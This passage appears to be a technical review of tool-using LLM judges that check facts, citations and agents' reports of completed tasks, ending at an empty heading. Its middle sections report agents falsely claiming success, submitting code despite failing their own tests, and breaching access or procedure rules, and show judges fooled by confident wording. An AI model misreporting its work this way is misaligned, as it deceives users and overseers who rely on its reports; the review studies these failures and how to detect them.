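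One likely reason is that asking for the "better" text does not make accuracy the top priority. The two answers came from the same model and were similar in style and quality, so small differences in wording may have decided the verdict. The detailed prompt also has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses, which may lead it to recall the relevant facts.

Findeis and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. The judge's own answer is probably not the whole explanation, because writing one helped GPT-4o only slightly in the test by Krumdick and colleagues. But the judges in that test graded single responses to different questions, so the effect may not be the same.

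The result probably also depends on the topics of the questions, which were specific objects such as famous buildings that appear often in training data. Search should have a larger advantage on events after the judge's training cutoff, but the test had no separate group of recent facts, so it does not show how much larger.

Access to search did not improve GPT-4o's judgments by itself. Findeis and colleagues gave the model a web search tool and a code interpreter but left out their system's separate steps and prompts. On all four sets of questions, it agreed with the known answers about as often as it did without tools, or less often. With a detailed prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. OpenAI has since trained newer models specifically to browse, so this result may not apply to current judges.

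### Web-enabled graders at OpenAI

OpenAI uses graders of this kind to report how often its models make factual errors. For GPT-5, a grader with web access checked responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could also browse. OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
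| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps show whether a model avoided errors by saying less. Saying less may explain a little of the improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, which made about 13% fewer correct claims per response. It explains hardly any of the difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

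To check the grader, OpenAI had people assess the claims independently, and they agreed with it on 75% of the claims. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many claims it checked or how many were false. Without those numbers, we can infer little about the grader's precision or recall from the 75% agreement rate.

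The comparison between models is more reliable than the exact error rates, because the same grader assessed all the models. In a second test, on questions from LongFact and FActScore, o3 graded its own answers as well as those of gpt-5-thinking, and found more than five times as many errors in its own. A bias toward its own answers would have made the gap smaller, so such a bias cannot explain the result.

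OpenAI used a web-enabled grader again for GPT-5.2. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe a different test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

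The second measure is easier to grade because the user has already pointed to the suspected error and so supplied some of the outside information, though users can be wrong too. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so error rates are higher than in normal use. Neither report says how often the grader agreed with people on this test, so the 75% from 2025 should not be taken as a measure of the newer results.

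### Checking that a cited paper exists

References to scientific papers are the part of factual prose most like package names. A reference has a title, authors and often a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a record of the publication. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a reference corresponds to a real record and whether its details match that record.

A reference's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is real. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that references follow fixed templates, which models can easily imitate. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which every invented reference named a real journal, and 18% of the invented references included a link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

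A look-up is therefore the obvious remedy, but no single database lists every paper. Kim and colleagues, who tested how well models recognise faulty references from memory, also tested several kinds of look-up:

| Method | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the DOI only | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 97% | 48% |
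| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a checking program as an optional tool | 99% | 43% |
| Checking program first, then Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99% | 4% |

A DOI check misses references that have no DOI or that combine a real DOI with the wrong details. Giving a model access to databases fixed most of the misses but caused many false alarms. In the same round of tests, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of the genuine references when working from memory, and database access more than tripled its false alarms.

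The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Each database covers only some of the literature and may not yet include recent papers, so real papers are often missing from one of them. A missing entry in one of these databases is therefore much weaker evidence that a paper does not exist than a missing PyPI entry is that a package does not exist on PyPI.

The last method in the table avoids most of this problem. A program with fixed rules first marks each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and the LLM investigates only the uncertain ones. If 2% of references are faulty, about one in three of this method's warnings would be correct, compared with about one in 22 when Sonnet 4.6 used the program as an optional tool. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. On a second set of references,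 the method flagged about 6% of the genuine ones.

Researchers who audit published papers are similarly cautious about missing records. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education research, searched the database Semantic Scholar for 904 references and found no matching title for 239. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained details that were demonstrably made up.

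In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai and colleagues (2026) also checked suspicious references by hand. If they found a similar paper, they counted the reference as hallucinated only if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source. This rule lowers the risk of false accusations but misses some invented references. They found hallucinated references in 295 of 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences. The share of such papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

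Researchers can estimate how many references in a very large collection are invented without identifying each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes an automatic search that matched 95.1% of references to known works. A model then cleaned up the unmatched references, because formatting errors alone had kept some from matching. The researchers compared the remaining unmatched share with the share before language models became common, and treated the excess as hallucinated. This comparison accounts for ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases, as long as these have not become more common for other reasons.

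Links have a similar problem with dates. A page may have disappeared since a model cited it, so a dead link does not prove that the model invented the address. An archived copy can sometimes settle the question, much as a package's creation date does.

A real reference can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. Checking this requires the full text, but Kim and colleagues chose to test only bibliographic details. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) attempt this harder check with 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. They require models to cite sources for their factual claims, and their judge searches the web repeatedly for evidence. Such a judge has to find the cited document, locate the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim, so it can find the right source and still misread it.

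## Checking what an agent says it did

The evidence for some claims, such as an agent's report that it issued a refund, is in a company's own systems and not on the web.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund order 1042, and the agent replies, "Your refund has been processed." Several things might have happened:

| What happened | Record of the agent's tool calls | Shop's database |
|---|---|---|
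| The agent issued the refund | refund call for order 1042, accepted | refund for order 1042 |
| The agent never tried | no refund call | no refund |
| The agent refunded the wrong order | refund call for order 1024, accepted | refund for order 1024 |
| The payment system rejected the refund later | refund call for order 1042, accepted | no refund |

The reply is the same in every row, so a judge that sees only the reply cannot tell the cases apart. A judge that also sees the tool calls, the agent's requests to other software, can notice that the refund call is missing or names the wrong order. But if the payment system accepted the call and rejected the refund later, the record looks the same as that of a real refund, and only the database shows the difference. So a judge can miss a false claim of success because it lacks the evidence or because it overlooks evidence it has.

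### How often agents report success falsely

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in two collections of agent records. The larger has 9,876 records of agents based on eight recent models taking tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the simulated system with the state the task required. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks.

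Advani searched the agent's last message in each of these failures for phrases such as "has been processed" and "I cannot", and counted a message as a false success if it claimed success and admitted no problem. This search found 616 false successes, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all the records. Another 753 agents admitted that they had not finished, and 361 messages were unclear. A person who checked 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

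The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share also varied by type of task, from 3% in the telecom tasks to 45% or more in the airline and shop tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may prevent false claims. But only the telecom tasks had this feature, and they differ from the others in many other ways.

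The second collection comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and similar tasks. Some AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". These agents used much older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

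### How well judges caught them

Advani gave 295 of the tau2-bench records to five LLM judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. The table gives AUROC for telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing:

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.488 | 0.576 |
| Full record and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 |
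| Full record, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| Record without the agent's last message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| Customer's requests, tool calls and results only | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Full record and the task's official specification | 0.529 | 0.632 |

None of the other three judges scored above 0.58. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when it could not see the agent's last message, which suggests that the message misled it. Advani also compared the judges' ratings of false successes and honest failures. The agents had failed in both groups, but the judges rated the confident messages as more successful, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

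Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and word pairs and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to occur with false success. On tasks outside their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, a similar classifier that used the agent's sequence of requests reached 0.95, while the best LLM judge reached 0.54. Advani thinks the AppWorld judges treated a long, complex sequence of requests as a sign of success, even if none of the requests changed anything.

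### Overlooked evidence and unfair comparisons

The tau2-bench judges had much of the evidence they needed. The full record included the results of the agent's tool calls, and the official specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. With that information, the judges could probably have been far more accurate, so many of their misses probably came from overlooking problems visible in the record, such as a missing refund call, rather than from being unable to see the database.

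Advani's selection of false successes also made the test harder for the judges. Every false success ended with a confident message and no apology, the style that misleads judges. The real successes did not have to meet this condition, so a trained classifier could learn to recognise the chosen wording. This does not seem to explain most of the classifier's advantage, because a version that never saw the last message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one that saw only that message. (These scores are higher than 0.83 because the training and test records shared tasks.) But a classifier trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored 0.69 at best, so it had evidently learned a good deal about how agents talk in one kind of business.

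Advani also compares how many false successes each method would find if staff reviewed the 10% of records it found most suspicious. The classifier found 72% of them and the best judge 13%. But the two methods worked on different mixes of records, as the published precision and recall show:

share of false successes in the set = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

This gives 10% × 50% ÷ 72%, or about 7%, for the classifier and 10% × 58% ÷ 13%, or about 45%, for the judge. Even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of its set could have found at most about 22% of the false successes in it. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the share of false successes in each set.

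The AppWorld result is weak evidence about judges. All 200 runs had failed, and Advani measured whether the judges could tell the 100 agents that claimed success from the 100 that admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The judges also saw only the names of the agent's requests, without their contents or results, and one prompt did not include the task. The classifier's 0.95 has the same problem, since the classifier also sorted only failed runs. It predicted whether a failed agent would claim success, which an operator can read in the database.

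A newer test, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge conversations from 25 agent configurations on the airline and shop tasks from tau2-bench. The judge reached an AUROC of 0.73 at telling successful conversations from failed ones when it saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, but 0.49 when it saw neither. The tool calls may not account for the whole difference, because the instructions also changed. Without the tool calls, the judge had to rate how the conversation felt to the customer.

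Even with the tool calls, 20% of the conversations that Opus 4.8 accepted had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. People who rated how satisfied they were with a smaller sample of conversations did no better than chance. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations they were satisfied with. Asking customers right after a conversation whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor way to find missing refunds.

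### Letting the judge inspect the system

When an agent operates a phone or computer through its screen, the record of what it did is often a series of screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists the mistakes judges make with them. One is "invisible state change", in which the agent has deleted a database entry or switched a setting but no screenshot shows it, so the judge wrongly reports a failure. In the opposite mistake, the judge reports success because a screen looks right, although the task is not done.

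A judge with access to the system can avoid these mistakes by inspecting it. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that first lists the conditions that must hold if the agent completed the task, then checks each one using system tools, the applications themselves or the screen. If the task was to save a document as a PDF in a certain folder, such a judge could list the folder's contents and open the file.

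Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much access helps. They collected 516 records of agents working on 155 tasks, which involved web research, files, Postgres databases and office documents. For all but the web research, they repeated the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the system, so that the judge could inspect the final state. The table compares two models with and without tools. F1 is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of failed cases that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly passed:

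| Tasks | Records | GPT-5-mini, F1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, F1 | Failed cases passed by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide web research | 27 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 44% → 41% |
| Deep web research | 156 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 21% → 36% |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 50% → 49% |
| Postgres | 100 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 70% → 57% |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 11% → 11% |
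| Word | 24 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 39% → 28% |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 33% → 19% |
| Average | 516 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 | |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models. GPT-5-mini gained most on office documents, probably because their records consist of clicks and keystrokes, so a judge without tools has to imagine the finished document. Inspecting a database adds less because a judge can already tell much of what a database command does by reading it.

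The average weights each row equally, so the office documents make up three-sevenths of it but only a fifth of the records. Weighting rows by their number of records would make the gain about 9.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 also overstates how well the judges did. Roughly half of the Postgres runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would score about 64, and GPT-5-mini scored only slightly higher even with tools.

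The last column matters most for false success. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed about half of the failed file tasks with tools, almost the same share as without them. Its F1 rose because it wrongly rejected 9% of the successful runs instead of 30%. Giving this judge tools would have done very little to help an operator catch missing work on those tasks.

A strong model without tools can also do better than a weak model with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the records alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools (72.4) but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 (77.3). Shi, Wang and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so these results don't show how much tools would have helped it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from 69.8 without tools to 62.7 with them.

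More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 77 with or without extended reasoning. Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use helped, especially when the original limit was low.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged a task involving files or databases, it had usually called a suitable tool. In more than 90% of these mistakes, it misread the result or drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, one task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, and the agent moved only one file from each pair. The judge found all seven pairs and considered that the task might require moving both files, but accepted the agent's version as defensible. The official answer was that the agent had failed, although the instruction seems open to both readings.

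### Using the record and the system together

A judge with access to the system may still need a record of the agent's actions. If a folder is empty at the end, the judge cannot tell whether the agent deleted a file or the file never existed. The record can show the deletion, and so can a copy of the system from before the agent started.

But the record can also make a judge less thorough. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave a DeepSeek model 150 computer tasks to judge. It made an average of 24.1 tool calls per task when it could inspect only the system, and 12.6 when it also had the agent's record. Some of the calls it skipped may have been unnecessary, since the record can help a judge decide where to look. In one case, though, the judge found the harm an agent had done when it could inspect only the system, but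 missed it when it also had the record.

Having both sources still seemed best for deciding whether the agent had completed its task. The F1 was 0.67 with the record and a description of the final screen, 0.73 with the system alone, and 0.75 with both. The differences are small, and the judge did not reach a verdict on every task in each version of the test.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a system that limits the influence of the agent's account. One instance of the model writes down the requirements from the task alone, before seeing anything the agent said, so the agent cannot replace the task with an easier one. Other instances propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. An ordinary program then combines the results and reports the outcome as unverified if the only evidence for success comes from the agent's record.

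They tested the system on command-line tasks with five runs each. On 36 of the tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, and the judge had to pick a successful one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 24 tasks when it only read the records and on 30 when it worked inside the new system. The comparison may favour the new system, because a task counted as solved if a successful run tied for first. The new system sorts runs into a few broad grades, so ties are more likely than with the read-only judge's fine-grained scores.

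Its six misses show where inspection can go wrong. In two tasks, the system accepted a failed run because it relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful run because it read one requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive check. One of these checks, for example, needed an image model that the test environment could not run. Inspection is also slow. When an agent used the system to check its work as it went, the whole job took about ten times as long.

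### Checks written in code

For many tasks, a program can check the result instead of a model. For the refund, a program could search the database for a refund with the right order number, amount and status. It would give the same answer every time, and a polite message from the agent could not influence it.

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check agents' work on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. The programs read saved files, settings databases and the applications' own interfaces. Each task has about seven checks on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it.

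People assessed the results of 120 tasks so that the coded checks could be compared with an LLM judge. The coded checks matched the human assessments on 113 tasks, and the judge matched them on 95. The judge read the agent's record and chose which screenshots to examine, but it could not query the applications, so small errors were easy to miss. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The two results look almost the same in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the error.

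This judge had no direct access to the final state, so the result does not show that code beats a judge with tools. Wei, Ma and colleagues also chose tasks that code can check and left out 17 that it could not, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

The checks also needed a lot of correction before they worked this well. Wei, Ma and colleagues compared the checks' verdicts with an LLM evaluator's in 450 trial runs. The two disagreed in 159 runs, and the coded check was wrong in 76 of these. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. On the 120 tasks, the checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% after, while the judge agreed with people on 95 tasks, or 79%. Most of the checks' advantage over the judge therefore came from the repairs, and an LLM had helped to find the errors.

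A fixed check can also test too little. In one of the command-line tasks that Sun, Chen and colleagues studied, the agent had to write a fast program for a matrix calculation, and the instructions gave an equation that every answer had to satisfy. The official test tried only one random matrix of each size, and it passed a program that breaks the equation for some two-by-two matrices with very large numbers. The inspecting judge found such a matrix after trying 4,083 matrices. Two of its four numbers are more than 10²³ in size, and the other two are smaller than 1. Many users would never work with such a matrix, but the instructions set no limit. The agent's own tests had also found a failure on a two-by-two matrix, but the agent submitted the program anyway.

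### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A check of the final state cannot show whether the agent reached it in an acceptable way. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of a question about what an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March. An agent might answer that Morgan could have known a customer was about to leave, because a report says so. If the report is from 12 March, Morgan could not have relied on it, even if the answer happens to be right. Flynt calls such an answer "state-invalid correct". Other examples are an answer that relies on a file the employee had no permission to open, and a claim that no report exists when the agent has searched only one of the places it could be.

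GroundEval checks for these problems with code. It records which documents the agent searched for and opened, and compares them with a written list of what was available, to whom and when. A person reviews the list before use. The system gives the final answer and the way the agent reached it separate scores, S₁ and S₂, and combines them with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

score = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂) × (1 − v)²

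Here v is the share of the agent's tool calls that broke a rule about access or dates. If an agent did everything else perfectly but a quarter of its calls broke a rule, its score would be 0.75², or about 0.56.

In one example, an agent was asked whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's internal wiki. The agent said no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. GroundEval scored the answer 0, while two LLM judges, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, scored it 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi praised the agent for checking all the activity on the relevant date.

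The judges had little chance of noticing the error because they saw only the question and the agent's explanation. A judge that also saw the list of documents the agent opened might have done much better, but Flynt did not test one. The agent's answer was wrong in all three of Flynt's detailed examples, so none shows a right answer drawn from the wrong evidence.

An analysis by Cao and colleagues (2026), which Advani cites, provides better evidence that such cases are common. It found that 27% to 78% of the customer-service tasks that agents had officially completed involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. The analysis relied partly on LLM judges to find the breaches, so these figures may also contain judging errors.

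One of Flynt's examples also suggests that a fixed scoring program needs checking. An agent opened restricted meeting transcripts and broke the access rules seven times. Its published score, 0.230, is what the formula gives if v is 0, so the program seems not to have applied the penalty.

### Choosing between code and a judge

Code works well for checking actions that a company's agents repeat many times. A shop can write one program that takes an order number and an amount and looks for a matching refund, then use it for every conversation about a refund. Someone may still have to read the conversation to work out which order the customer meant and what the shop's rules allowed. An LLM judge could do that and leave the look-up to the program. The judge would also be harder to mislead with confident wording if it had to state the expected refund before seeing the agent's last message.

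Code is less suitable when an agent can complete a task in many ways. A check that looks for a file at one path will miss it if the agent gave it another name. A judge that can search the system may find the file, but such judges still pass many failed tasks, as the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 show. They also cost more than code and may give a different verdict when run again.

Setia and colleagues suggest using an inspecting judge to improve the fixed checks. An operator would run the judge once over a large set of tasks, examine the cases where it disagrees with the fixed checks, and write new checks for the problems it found. The new checks would take little compute to run on every later task.

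Both methods also depend on the timing of the check. One agent in the study by Setia and colleagues had installed a keystroke logger, but it had not yet taken effect when the judge inspected the system, so the judge missed it. Similarly, a refund may appear as pending in the shop's database and fail a day later. An operator should therefore record a pending refund as unsettled and check it again after the payment system has had time to finish.

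## When a judge should look something up

Look-ups cost money, take time, and sometimes return wrong or misleading results, so an operator has to decide which claims are worth checking or let the judge decide.

### Four ways of choosing a tool

You et al. classify tool-using judges by what triggers a tool call. The simplest judges follow fixed rules, such as sending calculations to a code interpreter and package names to a registry. VerifiAgent, for example, first checks whether an answer is complete and consistent, then picks a tool based on the type of reasoning involved. Fixed rules are predictable, but they fail on kinds of claims that nobody anticipated.

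Other judges call a tool only when their evidence is weak. TALE, which grades without reference answers, searches the web when it lacks support for a verdict.

A judge can also choose each check based on what it has found so far. GUI-PRA does this when it assesses agents that operate software through a graphical interface. The approach suits long tasks, where nobody can tell in advance which screen matters.

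Finally, a judge can run a test that produces new evidence. Interaction-as-a-Judge, for example, operates an application that a model has built and observes how it behaves. Such tests can have side effects. A judge should not test a shop's refund system by issuing another refund, so it may need to test a copy of the system instead.

You et al. examined 34 tool-using judges. Of these, 17 could run code, 13 could search the web, and only two could operate a computer's interface.

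### When a look-up is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a call pays. Let m be the chance that the judge is wrong without a look-up, and e the chance that it is wrong after one, because the source is wrong or the judge misreads it. Let L be the cost of a wrong verdict and c the cost of the call. Without the call, the expected cost is mL. With it, the expected cost is eL + c. The judge should therefore look something up when

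L(m − e) > c, or equivalently m > e + c/L

If a wrong verdict costs $5, a registry query that costs $0.001 and is almost never wrong is worth making when m, the judge's error rate, exceeds 0.0002. No judge in the tests of package names came close to the corresponding 99.98% accuracy, so an operator can look up every name.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $5, and a web check costs $0.20 and is wrong 10% of the time. The check is worth its cost only when m, the judge's chance of being wrong without it, exceeds 0.1 + 0.20/5, or 0.14. The judge should therefore search if it is less than 86% sure. Raising the cost of a wrong verdict lowers the threshold for m only slightly. Even at $5,000, m would still have to exceed 0.1, because a check that is wrong more often than the judge makes its verdicts less accurate.

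The rule assumes that the judge adopts the tool's answer. This is the best policy whenever m is larger than e, provided the tool is equally reliable on true and false claims and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. Real sources often don't meet these conditions. A missing entry in a database of papers is weaker evidence than a match, so the two results need separate error rates. A web page may also repeat a myth that the judge learned in training.

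For expensive checks, the judge's average error rate is not enough. Suppose a judge has 1,000 claims to assess and is wrong on 10% of them. On 800 claims its chance of error is 2.5%, and on the other 200 it is 40%. With the web check above, the expected costs are:

| Policy | Wrong verdicts | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 100 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
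| Search for every claim | 100 | $500 | $200 | $700 |
| Search for the 200 doubtful claims | 40 | $200 | $40 | $240 |
| Search for 200 claims at random | 100 | $500 | $40 | $540 |

The saving depends entirely on recognising the doubtful claims.

### Whether judges know when they are unsure

Judges tend to be too confident, so they look things up too rarely. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges report confidence well above their actual accuracy. If a judge reports 95% confidence but is right 82% of the time, it will follow the rule and skip a web check that would have been worthwhile.

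Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured the gap for several open models. They grouped verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the differences. A result of 0.13 means that confidence was off by 13 percentage points on average. These are their results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

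| Source of the confidence figure | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge states it | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten verdicts | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

All three tests ask the judge to choose between responses. Asking this model ten times made the estimates worse, since it often repeated the same mistake. The probe is a small statistical model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. It did best on the two harder tests, although it had an advantage on PPE because its training data came from there. On RewardBench, where judges are usually right, high stated confidence was mostly justified and the probe's confidence estimates were too low. An operator can use a probe only with access to the model's internals, which companies that sell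 closed models rarely provide.

More recent results are better, at least for some tasks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. They accepted JEV's verdict when JEV was confident and sent the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of responses, they sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price. On two new and harder sets, they sent 74% of the pairs, and the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at three quarters of the price.

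JEV's confidence was worse at detecting its own errors when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched. On prose without a reference to check it against, every LLM judge tested was close to guessing but still confident.

That last result is the most relevant to claims that need outside information. In the successful cases, GPT-6 Astra read the same text as JEV and reasoned about it better, so JEV's confidence only had to indicate where the reasoning was difficult. To decide whether to search, a judge must also recognise when it lacks a fact, and these results give little reason to trust it to do so.

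An operator can test this on labelled examples of its own claims. Li and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough to set a useful threshold if the operator used a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the average. The cautious estimate lowered the risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. The examples should come from the task in question. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

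### Training a judge to use a tool

Instead of setting a threshold, developers can train a judge to decide when to call a tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge, TIR-Judge, can write and run Python code before giving its verdict. In one example, it compared two versions of a letter to a friend that had to be entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. Its program counted 58 Os in the first version and 60 in the second, and found lower-case text in the second. TIR-Judge correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second.

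The training used about 26,000 examples from maths, code, instruction following, chat and safety. The model made several attempts at each example, and training strengthened the behaviour that earned the highest reward. The reward is

R = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

where "correct" is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 if the output has the required format, the code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three tool calls. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if everything else is in order and 0.1 if not, while a wrong verdict earns nothing.

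For safety and general chat questions, TIR-Judge got full credit only if it did not run code. It learned when to run code partly from this fixed rule about the type of question, not only from whether the code helped.

Xu and colleagues trained one version on about 10,000 worked examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash before this stage. The other version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own attempts. The researchers kept attempts that reached the right verdict with working code, favouring short ones with few tool calls, then trained the original model on them and repeated the process. TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well as the version trained on Gemini's examples. Training the 8-billion-parameter model this way cost roughly $690.

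The judge had to be trained to benefit from the code tool. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct, giving Qwen3-8B the tool without training lowered its score from 67.5 to 65.9, while the trained TIR-Judge-Zero scored 72.0. In a separate comparison using the same training data, judges with the tool did better on reasoning and instruction following, but judges without it did slightly better on chat and safety.

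### Why standard tests show no clear advantage

Judges that use tools or several cooperating models do not always outscore ordinary reasoning judges, according to a comparison by You et al. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, the tool-using TIR-Judge scored highest at 83.7, while Think-RM, the best of three judges without tools, scored 73.9. On JudgeBench, they list TIR-Judge at 66.7, just below the 67.7 of RM-R1, which has no tools.

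The 66.7 appears to be a copying error. Xu and colleagues report that score, with the same four category scores, for a smaller TIR-Judge that grades one response at a time. The model that scored 83.7 on RM-Bench scored 72.0 on JudgeBench. The corrected figure puts it ahead of RM-R1 at a similar size, but the wider comparison is still mixed:

| Judge | Tool | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
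| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | runs code | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| RM-R1 7B | none | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| Think-RM 7B | none | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 32B | none | 78.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 67.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | runs code | 65.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | runs code | 74.6 | 80.9 |

Part of TIR-Judge's lead on RM-Bench comes from its base model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.9 without extra training. A larger judge without tools did better on both tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with the tool, partly because it sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit. VerifiAgent scored only 45.5 on JudgeBench when You and colleagues ran it, which is worse than guessing.

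These results are a poor measure of whether a judge can find missing evidence, because most questions in the two tests concern maths, code, logic, chat or safety, and a strong enough judge can settle many of them from the text. Running code helps with calculations but supplies no facts about the world. TIR-Judge's gains over Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench are consistent with this. It scored 81.8 against 75.0 on maths and 75.3 against 67.0 on reasoning, but only 66.0 against 65.4 on knowledge. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses, it beat Claude Opus 4 on maths by 84.1 to 74.9 but lost on factuality by 64.8 to 82.7.

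The tests also give every judge the same fixed responses and record only which one it prefers, so a judge that found the decisive evidence gets the same credit as one that guessed correctly. A better test would use claims that depend on outside information and run the same judge with and without access to that information, as AJ-Bench does for agents' work.

### Answering "cannot verify"

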